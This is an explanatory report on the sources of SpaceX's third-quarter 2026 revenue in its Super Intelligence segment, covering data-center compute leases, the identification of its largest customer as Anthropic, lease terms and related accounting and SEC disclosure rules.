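# Sources of SpaceX's Super Intelligence Revenue in the Third Quarter of 2026

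## What the Super Intelligence segment is and what it reported

Super Intelligence is SpaceX's name for its artificial intelligence business, one of three segments in its accounts, alongside rockets and the Starlink satellite internet service. The segment includes SpaceX's data centers, the Grok family of AI models, the coding tool Cursor and the social network X. SpaceX reported $7.56 billion of revenue for the segment for July to September 2026, a little over half of the company's $14.6 billion total.

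Most of the segment's $7.56 billion in revenue came from leasing computing capacity in SpaceX's data centers to other AI companies, and one customer paid about two thirds of the segment's total. SpaceX disclosed that an unnamed "Customer B" supplied 34.5% of company revenue in the quarter, and Bloomberg reported that this customer is Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue*). That share of the company's $14.6 billion in revenue is about $5.0 billion. Advertising brought in another $0.5 billion, and the remaining $2 billion or so came from smaller compute customers, Cursor, Grok and subscriptions to X.

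SpaceX reported the $7.56 billion and the 34.5% in its filings, but the name Anthropic comes from the press. The $5.0 billion and the "two thirds" are calculations that assume all of Customer B's purchases fall within this segment, which seems a safe assumption for an AI developer renting computers.

### How a rocket company came to own an AI business

The segment began as two other companies controlled by Elon Musk, SpaceX's founder and chief executive. Musk bought Twitter in 2022 and later renamed it X. In 2023 he founded xAI to develop the Grok AI models. xAI acquired X in March 2025, and SpaceX later bought the combined company.

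SpaceX announced that purchase on February 2, 2026, according to PitchBook's *SpaceX Initiation Report* (2026). Along with Grok and X, it acquired Colossus, which Morningstar's company profile, *Space Exploration Technologies Corp*, describes as a gigawatt-scale data center. In the S-1 it filed before selling shares to the public, SpaceX described itself as the first company to deploy a "coherent gigawatt-scale AI training cluster", a large group of chips that work together on building a model. Its pitch to investors thus emphasized the machines' use for building models, though within months the segment's main income would be rent from other companies.

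SpaceX's shares began trading on June 12, 2026. When it published its first results as a listed company in August, it called the segment "AI". It renamed the segment "Super Intelligence" in its third-quarter results on October 20, and shortens the name to "SI" in its *Form 10-Q* (2026), the quarterly report it files with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In AI research, superintelligence means a hypothetical system that far outperforms people at nearly every mental task, but SpaceX is not selling such a system. The renaming did not move any business between segments, so figures from before and after it are comparable.

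The segment contains:

- The data centers, mainly Colossus and the newer Colossus II. SpaceX gives their size in gigawatts, a measure of electrical power: 1.4 at the end of June 2026, up from 0.4 a year earlier.
- Grok, which is both a chatbot and the set of models behind it.
- Cursor, a tool that writes and edits software with AI. SpaceX agreed in the second quarter to buy its maker, Anysphere, for $60 billion, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported, and the third quarter is the first to include it.
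- X, which earns money from advertisers and from paying subscribers.

### The two revenue lines

SpaceX splits the segment's revenue into only two lines. In the third quarter, solutions and infrastructure brought in $7,022 million (93%) and advertising brought in $538 million (7%), according to EconoTimes' account of the filing, *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026).

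Advertising revenue is the easier of the two to interpret. It is what companies pay to show people ads, and it comes from the business that X brought with it.

Solutions and infrastructure covers everything else. "Infrastructure" is computing capacity that customers rent under contracts SpaceX calls cloud services agreements. "Solutions" is software and subscriptions, meaning Grok, Cursor and the paid tiers of X. The total therefore combines a person's X subscription of a few dollars a month with the rent an AI developer pays for a large part of a data center. Rental revenue depends on a handful of contracts and on how fast SpaceX can install chips, while subscription revenue depends on a great many people deciding each month whether to keep paying.

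The mix of revenue sources mattered less when Super Intelligence revenue was small. It was $475 million in the first quarter of 2026 and $2,194 million in the second, according to the second-quarter earnings release from SpaceX (2026). SpaceX put the additional second-quarter revenue from new cloud services agreements at $1.6 billion, which leaves about $0.6 billion from other sources. The second quarter, which predates the arrival of Cursor, is the last for which the company's own figures allow a rough split between rent and other revenue.

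Before the leases, the segment earned most of its revenue from advertising. *Financial Review* (2026), an unofficial digest of SpaceX's prospectus, lists advertising revenue of $2,323 million in 2023, out of $2,961 million for the whole segment. By 2025 advertising had fallen to $1,844 million of $3,201 million, still well over half. Advertising revenue rose by nearly half between the second and third quarters of 2026, from $367 million to $538 million, but its share of the total fell to 7% in the third quarter because the segment's other revenue line grew far faster.

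### How fast it grew, and why

| Quarter | Segment revenue | Kind of figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July–September 2025 | $813 million | Filed |
| October–December 2025 | about $923 million | Calculated |
| January–March 2026 | $818 million | Filed |
| April–June 2026 | $2,561 million | Filed |
| July–September 2026 | $7,560 million | Filed |

The figure for the fourth quarter of 2025 is the full-year total of $3,201 million minus the $1,465 million that SpaceX reported for the first half and the $813 million it reported for the third quarter.

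Revenue was more or less flat until the spring of 2026. It dipped in the first quarter because advertising revenue fell to $343 million, from an average of about $487 million in the previous two quarters (again calculated from the annual and half-year figures). Total segment revenue then tripled in the second quarter and almost tripled again in the third. The third quarter alone brought in more than any two of the years 2023, 2024 and 2025 combined.

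Analysts had expected the segment's revenue to grow to $6.47 billion, according to Gerut's *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (2026), and it beat that forecast by over $1 billion. ABC News' *SpaceX revenue soars 161% as AI business grows* (2026) reported that the segment also made an operating profit (before interest and tax) of $431 million, after a loss of $1.26 billion in the second quarter.

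According to EconoTimes, SpaceX attributed the rise since 2025 mainly to new cloud services agreements, the acquisition of Cursor and greater adoption of Grok. The company did not put a dollar amount on any of the three, and their contributions almost certainly differed greatly in size.

Segment revenue was $6.7 billion higher than in the same quarter of 2025. If Customer B is Anthropic, whose lease is new in 2026, its $5.0 billion accounts for about three quarters of the increase. The remaining $1.7 billion or so must have come from the other compute customers, all of Cursor's revenue, growth in Grok and X subscriptions, and any growth in advertising.

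Comparing the third quarter with the second gives a similar answer. Solutions and infrastructure revenue rose by $4.8 billion. New cloud agreements contributed $1.6 billion from all customers in the second quarter, while Customer B alone paid about $5.0 billion in the third. Rent therefore grew by at least $3.4 billion, about 70% of the increase, and the true share is higher if other tenants' payments grew too. Both checks depend on Bloomberg's identification of Customer B, or at least on Customer B being a data center tenant, but it is hard to see what other part of the company could have gained a new customer of that size within two quarters.

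### Why the 2025 figure includes businesses SpaceX did not yet own

The $813 million for the third quarter of 2025 covers a period before SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026. In 2025, SpaceX had no Grok, X or AI segment.

When one company buys another from unrelated owners, it normally adds the new business to its accounts from the day the deal closes and leaves earlier periods unchanged. US accounting rules are different when the same person or company controls both sides, as Musk did with SpaceX and xAI. Such a deal counts as a rearrangement of businesses that already belonged together, so the buyer restates its past accounts as if the two had been combined for as long as they had the same controlling owner.

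The restated history and an outside estimate both fit this treatment. The digest of the prospectus shows AI revenue going back to 2023, when xAI was a new company and had not yet taken over X. Most of that year's AI revenue came from X's advertising. Before the restatement, PitchBook's analysts, working without SpaceX's accounts, estimated the company's 2025 revenue at nearly $16 billion. The restated total is $18.7 billion. Without the AI segment's $3.2 billion, it is $15.5 billion, close to PitchBook's estimate for rockets and satellites alone.

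The restatement helps in measuring growth because it includes Grok and X in both the 2025 and 2026 figures. Without it, the segment would have had no revenue in 2025 and only about two months of revenue in the first quarter of 2026.

Cursor's sales are included in the $7,560 million of revenue but not in the earlier $813 million. SpaceX bought Cursor from outside owners, so under the ordinary accounting rule its sales count only from the closing date onward. Part of the increase is therefore revenue that Cursor was already earning under its previous owners, and the two filed revenue lines don't show how large that part is.

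### What a 10-Q must disclose about large customers

A 10-Q contains unaudited financial statements, notes that explain them, and management's discussion of what changed and why. Large customers usually appear in the notes because of a provision, often called the 10% rule, in the US accounting standards on segment reporting.

If one outside customer supplies 10% or more of a public company's revenue, the company must disclose that fact, the amount, and which segments earned it. Many companies give a percentage instead of a dollar amount. Companies under common control count as one customer, as do all US federal agencies together. This accounting standard is written mainly for annual accounts, but SEC rules require quarterly reports to disclose material changes since the last annual accounts. A new customer that supplies a third of revenue is such a change.

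The rule does not require a company to name the customer, so SpaceX's filing referred only to "Customer B", and Bloomberg later identified it. If a large customer buys from more than one segment, the company may also withhold how that customer's spending is split between them.

SpaceX does not have to mention smaller customers in the customer note. The threshold is 10% of the whole company's revenue, so it rose from $470 million in the first quarter, when revenue was $4.7 billion, to about $1.46 billion in the third. A tenant could have paid $1.4 billion for computing capacity in the third quarter without being mentioned.

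SpaceX also withheld some information that investors would have liked but the rule doesn't cover. EconoTimes noted that the company did not identify its cloud customers' industries or say how much of the segment's revenue came from outside the technology sector. Craig Moffett, an analyst at the research firm MoffettNathanson, had argued that same week that the AI investment boom ultimately needs businesses in other sectors to pay for AI products and services. If SpaceX's cloud customers are themselves AI developers, their ability to keep paying SpaceX depends on finding such buyers, or on investors who will fund them until they do.

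## How SpaceX's compute leases work

Under a SpaceX compute lease, another AI company pays a fixed monthly fee to use a set number of chips in SpaceX's data centers. The chips are Nvidia graphics processing units (GPUs), which do most of the calculation in training and running AI models. SpaceX owns the machines and supplies the power, cooling and networking, while the tenant provides its own models.

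Before its shares began trading, SpaceX published the main terms of two leases, one signed with Anthropic on May 3, 2026, and one signed with Google on June 5. The leases differ in size but are structured similarly.

### From construction to cancellation

SpaceX has to prepare the building, arrange the electricity and buy the chips before a tenant owes anything. It then hands over the capacity in stages, and the tenant pays a reduced fee during this capacity ramp. *SpaceX, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) noted that SpaceX gave no amount or minimum for the reduced fee in either contract.

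Once the ramp ends, the tenants pay their full monthly fees, $1.25 billion for Anthropic and $920 million for Google. Both contracts nominally run to the middle of 2029.

A tenant may be able to end its lease if SpaceX delivers late. Bloomberg's *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (2026) reported that Google could terminate its contract if its chips were not available by September 30. According to Cape Fear Advisors, SpaceX had a one-month grace period after that date, after which Google could end the contract or keep fewer chips at a proportionally lower fee.

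Either side may also leave on 90 days' notice without giving a reason. Google's contract allows this only after December 31, 2026. In the S-1 passage that Willison (2026) quotes, SpaceX mentioned the 90 days for Anthropic's contract but no initial period. Musk then wrote on X that the agreement was "a 180-day lease with a mutual 90-day cancellation notice thereafter", according to MetaTrader's *The 180-Day Lease Holding Up SpaceX's $2 Trillion IPO*. Even by Musk's account, the three-year contract binds Anthropic for only about nine months.

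Musk also wrote that SpaceX had asked for the short commitment because, if computing power became very scarce, the company "might need it back". That is plausible for a company that trains its own models, but the explanation also suits SpaceX because it could reassure investors about a contract that the customer can cancel.

### Colossus and Colossus II

The leased chips are in and around Memphis, Tennessee. Colossus is a single data center in the city. Colossus II is a group of data centers in Memphis and in Southaven, just over the state line in Mississippi. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) has details of three of the clusters there:

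| Cluster | Nvidia chips | Power | Time to bring online |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colossus, first | about 100,000 H100 | about 130 megawatts | 122 days |
| Colossus II, first | about 110,000 GB200 | about 210 megawatts | 91 days |
| Colossus II, second | 110,000 GB300 | 220 megawatts | 64 days |

SpaceX cited an industry benchmark of about two years to build a new 100-megawatt data center. It saved time on the first cluster by using the shell of an existing factory. It also generates electricity on site and stores it in large batteries, so it depends less on how quickly the local utility can connect it.

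SpaceX measures its total capacity in "nameplate" gigawatts, the rated power of its installed computing equipment. The figure was 1.0 gigawatt at the end of March 2026, 1.4 at the end of June and 1.7 at the end of September. Nameplate capacity doesn't show how many of the chips paying customers were using.

Based on the September figure in EconoTimes' *SpaceX Reports 1.7 Gigawatts of Compute Capacity as Sites Expand* (2026), capacity grew by about 21% between June and September, while the segment's revenue grew by 195%. New construction can therefore explain only a small part of the revenue growth. Cursor's arrival explains some of the rest, but most of it must have come from SpaceX charging more for capacity it already had.

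SpaceX is still building quickly. In August it expected to end the year with just over 2 gigawatts, but by October its chief financial officer, Bret Johnsen, was forecasting 2.5 to 3 gigawatts. EconoTimes described an internal email, first reported by Business Insider, that offered employees a 20% pay premium for six-week assignments in Memphis or Southaven.

### Why SpaceX had chips to rent out

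SpaceX's AI business built Colossus to develop Grok and still trains Grok there. According to the S-1 passage Willison quotes, the business was training its next model, Grok 5, at Colossus II while offering "select compute capacity" to other companies. WIRED's *SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $15 Billion a Year* quotes SpaceX as saying it had "sufficient capacity" for both its own models and the leases.

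The most likely explanation for the spare capacity is that SpaceX installed chips faster than it needed them to develop and run Grok. Idle chips are expensive because they lose value as newer ones come out. The AI segment had an operating loss of $2.5 billion on revenue of $818 million in the first quarter of 2026, so SpaceX had a strong reason to lease out the spare chips.

SpaceX hasn't disclosed the share of capacity it keeps, but the chip counts allow a rough estimate. Cape Fear Advisors put the two leases at roughly 325,000 chips for Anthropic and 110,000 for Google. The clusters in the table use between 1.3 and 2 kilowatts per chip, depending on the chip model, so 435,000 chips would need between 0.57 and 0.87 gigawatts, or between a third and a half of SpaceX's capacity at the end of September. The rest would have been left for Grok, smaller tenants, any chips the two big tenants added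 later, and equipment not yet in service.

### When rent becomes revenue

Under US accounting rules, a company records revenue when it provides a service, regardless of when the customer pays. If a tenant has access to its chips throughout August, the fee for August counts as August revenue. If the tenant pays in advance, SpaceX records the payment as a liability until it provides the service. If SpaceX bills afterward, it records the revenue before it receives the cash.

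Revenue during the ramp roughly follows the capacity delivered if accountants treat the contract as a service. If they treat it as a lease in the strict sense, because the tenant controls particular machines, they usually spread the total rent evenly over the binding period, and some revenue would appear earlier than the fees. SpaceX calls the contract a "cloud services agreement", which suggests it is treated as a service, though the name doesn't determine the accounting.

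A simplified example shows how a ramp affects quarterly results. Suppose a tenant signs in the spring and agrees to pay reduced fees of $200 million in May and $500 million in June, then $1 billion a month from July.

| Quarter | First month | Second month | Third month | Revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April–June | $0 | $200 million | $500 million | $700 million |
| July–September | $1,000 million | $1,000 million | $1,000 million | $3,000 million |
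| October–December | $1,000 million | $1,000 million | $1,000 million | $3,000 million |

Revenue more than quadruples in the third quarter under existing contracts. It then stops growing, which does not indicate a problem.

Customer B supplied 19.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the second quarter, according to The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* (2026). That is about $1.5 billion, compared with about $5.0 billion in the third quarter. If Customer B is Anthropic, the end of the ramp explains most of the $3.5 billion increase. Three months at the published full fee come to $3.75 billion, so about $1.3 billion of the third-quarter revenue must have come from additional purchases.

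### What the contract totals count

The headline value of a lease is its monthly fee multiplied by the number of months in the full term. The Anthropic and Google leases have a combined headline value of about $75 billion. Cape Fear Advisors calculated in June that the disclosed terms could oblige the two customers to pay at most about $9 billion, on the assumption that Anthropic could give notice at any time.

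At the end of June, SpaceX's backlog, the value of signed contracts it had yet to fulfill, was $47.5 billion for the entire company. That is well below the headline value of these two leases and much closer to the binding amount, even though it also includes rocket launches and government satellite work.

SpaceX said the agreements signed in the second quarter had already produced $1.6 billion of revenue and carried $14.1 billion in contracted sales, SiliconANGLE reported. The $14.1 billion probably counts only the fees that customers could not avoid by giving notice. On Musk's account of the terms, Anthropic could not leave before late January 2027, so its fees from the start of July to then come to about $8.6 billion. Google could not leave before the end of March 2027, barring late delivery, so its full fees from October come to about $5.5 billion. The two amounts add up to $14.1 billion.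 The match could be partly luck, since this calculation leaves out anything Google paid during its ramp-up, but it is hard to get near $14.1 billion from the full three-year terms.

SpaceX then signed another $6.7 billion of agreements in the first few weeks of the third quarter. Johnsen announced them on the August 4 earnings call, according to the transcript in Statementdog's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp (SPCX) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). The agreements cover six months and begin ramping in October, so they contributed nothing to third-quarter revenue. The $6.7 billion excludes anything signed after the call.

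No third-quarter figure corresponds exactly to the $1.6 billion. The closest is the roughly $5.0 billion from Customer B, which excludes all other tenants. EconoTimes reported that SpaceX had signed additional agreements and was preparing more capacity for outside customers, but gave no total value for the new contracts.

These contracts are also the main basis for SpaceX's forecast of $100 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, meaning December's revenue multiplied by twelve. Johnsen gave the forecast on the August call, and Musk told analysts that the company would get there "if we basically did nothing", The Next Web reported. SpaceX would need about $8.3 billion of revenue in December, compared with a monthly average of $4.9 billion in the third quarter. Google's full fee would add at most $0.9 billion a month, and the $6.7 billion of agreements would add an average of about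 $1.1 billion. SpaceX will probably have to do more than Musk suggested, because roughly $1.4 billion a month would still have to come from later leases, Cursor, Starlink and everything else.

### The claim that new chips pay for themselves within a year

Johnsen also said that new spending on computing capacity was paying for itself in less than a year. He told analysts that this made it "almost" like the cost of goods sold, an everyday expense of making sales. He contrasted it with assets such as launch sites, which he expected to be useful to SpaceX for a couple of decades.

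An even more favorable figure circulated before the share sale. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* reports that PitchBook found a draft of the S-1 that put the cost of the first two Colossus II clusters at $2.7 million per megawatt. At that cost, Anthropic's monthly fee implied a payback of less than a month.

The figure of $2.7 million per megawatt almost certainly excludes the chips. At that rate, the two clusters would have cost about $1.2 billion, including buildings and cooling, or about $5,300 for each of their 220,000 chips. Nvidia's chips of that generation sell for tens of thousands of dollars each. In the version of the S-1 it filed in June, SpaceX made its cost claim specifically about "data center construction costs", which fits this reading.

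Johnsen's claim of payback in less than a year holds up better. Cape Fear Advisors estimated that SpaceX had spent roughly $20 billion to reach about one gigawatt. At that rate, the 0.22 gigawatts needed for Google's chips would cost $4.4 billion, or about five months of Google's full fee. On less favorable figures, the segment's capital expenditure was about $32 billion in the second and third quarters, while capacity grew by 0.7 gigawatts. At that rate, the lease would take about eleven months to pay back. The true figure is probably between the two, because part of the $32 billion went on capacity that was not yet online.

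Both calculations compare spending with revenue, before the cost of electricity, staff and interest. Payback would take longer if measured by profit, and Johnsen did not say which measure he was using. The more serious problem is that Google is bound to pay the full fee for only about six months. If payback takes eleven months, SpaceX needs Google to stay well beyond its first chance to leave, or another tenant at a similar price.

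### Will the tenants stay?

Several commentators doubt that the income will last. The Primer Desk (2026) pointed out that customers can cancel on 90 days' notice, but SpaceX cannot cancel the capital commitments that pay for their chips. Sridhar Tayur, a professor of operations management at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2026) that the notice clause helps SpaceX if it needs the chips back for Grok, but also lets customers leave when they find cheaper capacity. He asked whether renting out infrastructure would become a permanent part of the business or be a one-off.

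Several kinds of companies could offer cheaper capacity. Fortune (2026) described a growing group of "neoclouds", companies that mainly rent out computing power for AI, that are racing to build data centers. Large technology companies may also start leasing out capacity. In July, Meta was reportedly in talks to lease capacity to Anthropic in a deal worth up to $10 billion, so Anthropic, SpaceX's largest tenant, may already have been considering other suppliers.

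Moffett's objection, that the AI boom needs paying customers outside technology, applies even if SpaceX keeps every tenant for now. If AI developers sell mostly to other technology companies, which are spending investors' money in the hope of future AI revenue, they all depend on investors continuing to fund that spending. According to EconoTimes, the research firm Gartner estimated that data center owners need $8.5 trillion through 2030 and will get at most $3.6 trillion in revenue linked to AI. It also expected more than 80% of neoclouds to lose their independence by then. These industry forecasts don't show whether SpaceX's tenants are short of customers.

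SpaceX replies that computing power is scarce, so a tenant that left would be easy to replace. According to Statementdog's summary of the August call, management said demand for AI computing was growing 200% a year and supply only 20%. Johnsen said the terms were improving for SpaceX with each agreement, and in October he said many customers were still asking for capacity.

The best evidence that compute is scarce is that SpaceX signed $6.7 billion of agreements within weeks, for capacity that tenants would not begin using until October. Companies with plenty of alternatives would have less reason to commit in advance. But a six-month contract is weak evidence about demand in 2028, and SpaceX has an obvious interest in describing its product as scarce. Third-quarter revenue is also weak evidence of tenants' loyalty because, by Musk's account of the lease, Anthropic could not have left by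 the end of September, and neither could Google, unless SpaceX failed to deliver.

SpaceX differs most from a typical neocloud in how it borrows. A neocloud often borrows to buy chips and repays the loan out of rent, so its lenders care a great deal about how long customers have committed to stay. If lenders lost confidence in those leases, the neocloud could struggle to buy more chips or refinance the ones it has. SpaceX raised $85.7 billion from its share sale and $25 billion from bonds with an average life of 11.7 years, and its borrowing was based on the credit of the whole company. It therefore has much more time to find a new tenant if a customer leaves.

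That protection is limited because SpaceX may come to depend far more on lenders than it does now. Gerut cited analysts' forecasts that its debt would rise from $50.7 billion in 2025 to $350 billion in 2029. Its shares had already fallen by as much as 11% in August after it reported higher spending than investors expected.

SpaceX's other businesses also can't cover the cost of the build-out from their profits. The Connectivity segment, mostly Starlink, made an operating profit of $2.4 billion in the third quarter, while the company's capital expenditure was $19.6 billion. A larger source of funds is the $100 billion in cash and securities that SpaceX held at the end of June. *SpaceX Reports Lots of Red Ink and Makes Big Promises* (Peers) puts the cash it burned in the second quarter at $16 billion. At that rate the money would last about six quarters, or longer if the leases keep bringing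 in as much cash as they did in the third quarter.

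## Anthropic, the largest customer

Customer B accounted for 34.5% of SpaceX's $14.575 billion in third-quarter revenue, which is about $5.03 billion, or $1.68 billion a month. That is 67% of the segment's revenue and 72% of its solutions and infrastructure revenue. SpaceX rounded the percentage to one decimal place, so the true amount could be up to about $7 million higher or lower.

The calculation requires only SpaceX's own figures, but attributing the result to Anthropic requires more evidence because SpaceX has not named Anthropic in a filing since June.

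### When the payments began

*Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) collects the percentages of revenue that SpaceX has reported in its filings for Customer B. The table multiplies these percentages by SpaceX's total revenue, which was $7.81 billion in the second quarter (Axios, *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO*, 2026).

| Period in 2026 | Company revenue (filed) | Customer B's share (filed) | Revenue from Customer B (calculated) |
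| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April–June | $7.81 billion | 19.5% | about $1.52 billion |
| July–September | $14.58 billion | 34.5% | about $5.03 billion |
| January–September | about $27.1 billion | 24.2% | about $6.55 billion |

Revenue from Customer B in the second and third quarters adds up to within a few million dollars of the nine-month total, which leaves almost nothing for January to March. Rounding in the published figures could hide up to about $40 million, but even then Customer B was at most a very small customer before April.

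Customer B accounted for about 95% of second-quarter revenue from newly signed cloud services agreements, or $1.52 billion of the $1.6 billion that SiliconANGLE reported.

### The evidence that Customer B is Anthropic

Bloomberg identified Customer B as Anthropic on October 29, citing one person familiar with the matter. The source insisted on anonymity because the information was private, according to 杨's Chinese account of the report, *SpaceX最大单一客户曝光，Anthropic每月付款逾30亿美元，Q3营收占比超1/3*. Stanciuc reported that Anthropic declined to comment and SpaceX did not respond.

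Bloomberg relied on only one anonymous source to identify Anthropic as Customer B, which supplied about a third of SpaceX's revenue, but SpaceX's customer disclosures and Anthropic's published fee nearly confirm it. SpaceX disclosed two customers that each supplied more than 10% of its third-quarter revenue. Anthropic's published fee for three months was $3.75 billion, or about 26% of that revenue, so it should be one of them. The smaller of the two supplied only 16.6%, or about $2.4 billion, so Anthropic must be Customer B unless it paid far less than it had agreed to.

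Google, the other tenant with a large published contract, is too small to be Customer B. It signed in June, so even a whole month at its full monthly fee of $920 million would have fallen short of Customer B's $1.52 billion in the second quarter. Three months at that fee would have produced $2.76 billion in the third quarter. The Next Web concluded in August that the second-quarter share pointed to Anthropic.

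Anthropic, which is preparing to go public, added third-quarter results to its S-1 on November 2. It reported revenue of $16,956 million and an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic attributed the loss primarily to $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for a program that matches donations.

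*Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares that $5.0 billion with Customer B's $5.03 billion and notes that neither company's filing connects them. Anthropic did not name the supplier of its short-term compute and may have had several. But if Anthropic is Customer B, its SpaceX rent leaves almost none of the $5.0 billion for other suppliers. Anthropic's entire expense for compute and infrastructure was $9.86 billion. If the SpaceX rent came on top of the $5.0 billion, the two would exceed that total even without any payments to Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

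The match supports Bloomberg's report but doesn't prove the identification on its own, since two large companies can report similar numbers by chance. If Anthropic had disclosed $2 billion of short-term compute, the report would have been hard to believe.

If the $5.0 billion is mostly rent to SpaceX, Anthropic treats agreements that nominally run into 2029 as short-term, presumably because it can cancel them within months.

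### How the contract grew

Anthropic announced the lease on May 6, three days after signing it. The lease covered all the capacity at Colossus 1, the original Memphis data center, which Anthropic said had more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. The announcement did not include a price or an end date.

SpaceX disclosed the fee and the May 2029 end date in its S-1 on May 20. By then, the lease also covered capacity at Colossus II. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) described it as an expanded deal. An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed the $1.25 billion monthly fee to Business Insider, according to *Anthropic Is Paying SpaceX $1.25 Billion a Month for AI Compute* (2026). At that fee, Anthropic paid about $3,850 a month, or a little over $5 an hour, for each of the roughly 325,000 GPUs listed in SpaceX's final prospectus of June 12.

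All public information about the later terms comes from Anthropic's side. Reuters reported on September 29 that a confidential draft of Anthropic's S-1 listed a maximum value of $84.5 billion (龙, *Anthropic与SpaceX算力协议规模曝光，最高达845亿美元较此前披露翻倍*). The version Anthropic published on October 26 listed a maximum of $120.5 billion. Anthropic explained that it had signed and amended several agreements with SpaceX between May and October.

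| Date | Source of the terms | Full monthly fee | Maximum total | When either side could first give notice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 20 | SpaceX's S-1 | $1.25 billion | about $45 billion | no initial period mentioned |
| June 12 | SpaceX's final prospectus | $1.25 billion | about $45 billion | after three months |
| September 29 | Reuters, on Anthropic's draft S-1 | not reported | $84.5 billion | not reported |
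| October 26 | Anthropic's S-1 | about $3.1 billion | $120.5 billion | January and March 2027 |

The fee will not reach $3.1 billion a month until SpaceX delivers all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December. Customer B's monthly average of $1.68 billion in the third quarter is between the June and December fees, as expected for a customer that is still receiving more capacity.

The size is also about right if the monthly fee rose in equal steps from $1.25 billion in July to $3.1 billion in December. July, August and September would then bring in $1.25 billion, $1.62 billion and $1.99 billion, for a total of $4.86 billion, compared with the $5.03 billion that Customer B paid. SpaceX may instead have delivered the capacity in a few large blocks, and many other paths would fit, but the third-quarter figure is consistent with both published fees without unusual assumptions.

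On the same straight line, fourth-quarter revenue would be about $8.2 billion. Existing agreements alone could therefore add about $3 billion to the segment's quarterly revenue by the end of the year, if SpaceX delivers on time.

This also makes the company's target of $100 billion in annualized revenue look easier to reach than it did in August, based on the published leases. Google's full fee and the $6.7 billion of later agreements left the company about $1.4 billion a month short of the target. Anthropic's fee is due to rise by almost exactly that much from its third-quarter average.

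The $6.7 billion probably already includes part of that increase. Those six-month agreements run from October 2026 to March 2027, when one of Anthropic's two initial periods also ends. SpaceX did not name the buyers, so the matching dates only suggest an overlap, but counting both amounts in full would be a mistake.

The contract's end date may have moved too. Cape Fear Advisors calculated that $120.5 billion is more than Anthropic would spend by May 2029, the original final month. Based on Customer B's payments through September, Anthropic would reach that maximum in October or November 2029 if it pays between $1.68 billion and $3.1 billion in each of October and November 2026 and the full fee from December. If the agreements still end in May, about $15 billion to $18 billion would go unspent. Either is possible, because Anthropic said only that the terms extend "into 2029" and the total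 is an upper limit.

### Why Anthropic rents from a competitor

Anthropic's Claude competes with SpaceX's Grok. Anthropic's rent helps pay for data centers where SpaceX trains Grok, and SpaceX can eventually take back the chips Anthropic rents.

Anthropic's explanation is that demand grew faster than its long-term supply of compute. In its S-1, it said it buys short-term compute "during periods of high demand" and plans to replace it later with cheaper long-term capacity. Its quarterly revenue had risen from $1,382 million to $16,956 million in a year. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the company's success depends on access to compute.

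Anthropic could not have met such a surge by ordering new data centers. SpaceX cited a benchmark of two years to build a 100-megawatt data center, so Anthropic would have needed to start construction in mid-2024 to use one in the summer of 2026. SpaceX already had chips running and began delivering them in the month the two companies signed.

Anthropic's compute chief, Tom Brown, wrote in May that the company would use Colossus for inference, which is running finished models to answer users' requests. Inference suits a lease with a short commitment because a company can usually spread requests across several suppliers and shift them when one contract ends. Moving a large training run partway through is much more disruptive. The need was urgent because a shortage of inference capacity means slower answers or tighter usage limits for paying customers.

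Anthropic said that its short-term compute "currently costs significantly more" than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts. Short-term compute made up about half of Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense for the quarter. That expense rose 77% from the second quarter while Anthropic's revenue rose 47%, so the expense grew from 48 to 58 cents per dollar of revenue.

Between the two quarters, Customer B's payments to SpaceX rose by $3.5 billion and Anthropic's total compute expense rose by about $4.3 billion. If Customer B is Anthropic, SpaceX received roughly four fifths of Anthropic's increase.

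Even at that price, the lease may have been a reasonable purchase. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic's adjusted profit, which excludes stock-based pay and the donation charges, rose slightly although its margin fell from 19% to 15%. Higher sales more than made up for the lower margin. These figures don't show how many customers Anthropic would have lost without SpaceX's chips.

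### When either side can leave

Two groups of terms now govern the lease. Either company can end the agreement on 90 days' notice, but neither can give notice until January 2027 under one group and March 2027 under the other. The earliest possible end dates are therefore early April and the end of May 2027.

Anthropic has not disclosed how the $3.1 billion a month divides between the agreements. It would be bound to pay roughly $16 billion from October 2026 onward if nearly all of that fell under the agreement that opens in January, and closer to $25 billion if nearly all of it fell under the other. Including what Customer B had paid by the end of September, the committed amount is about a fifth to a quarter of the $120.5 billion headline figure.

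The length of Anthropic's first commitment, in May, is unclear because SpaceX's final prospectus gives three months and Musk gave 180 days. The $14.1 billion of contracted sales matched the binding fees if Musk's figure is right. Under the prospectus terms, Anthropic could have left in early November, and the same calculation gives only about $10.5 billion.

The two companies may have lengthened the initial period over the summer. In its August report, SpaceX replaced the three months with "a number of months" and stopped naming Anthropic in connection with the period. Otherwise, the match with Musk's account was a coincidence.

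Musk wrote that the arrangement may stop altogether or may be renewed "at a lower price, the same price, a higher price," according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*.

### What SpaceX told the SEC

The lease's flexibility helped SpaceX avoid publishing it. A company selling shares to the public in the US normally has to attach its important contracts to its registration statement, where investors can read them. It can leave out contracts made in the ordinary course of business, but there are four exceptions, including any contract on which the business is "substantially dependent".

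On May 29, the SEC's staff asked SpaceX whether it had considered filing the Anthropic agreement. Cape Fear Advisors pointed out that the contract was worth about $15 billion a year to a company whose 2025 revenue was $18.7 billion.

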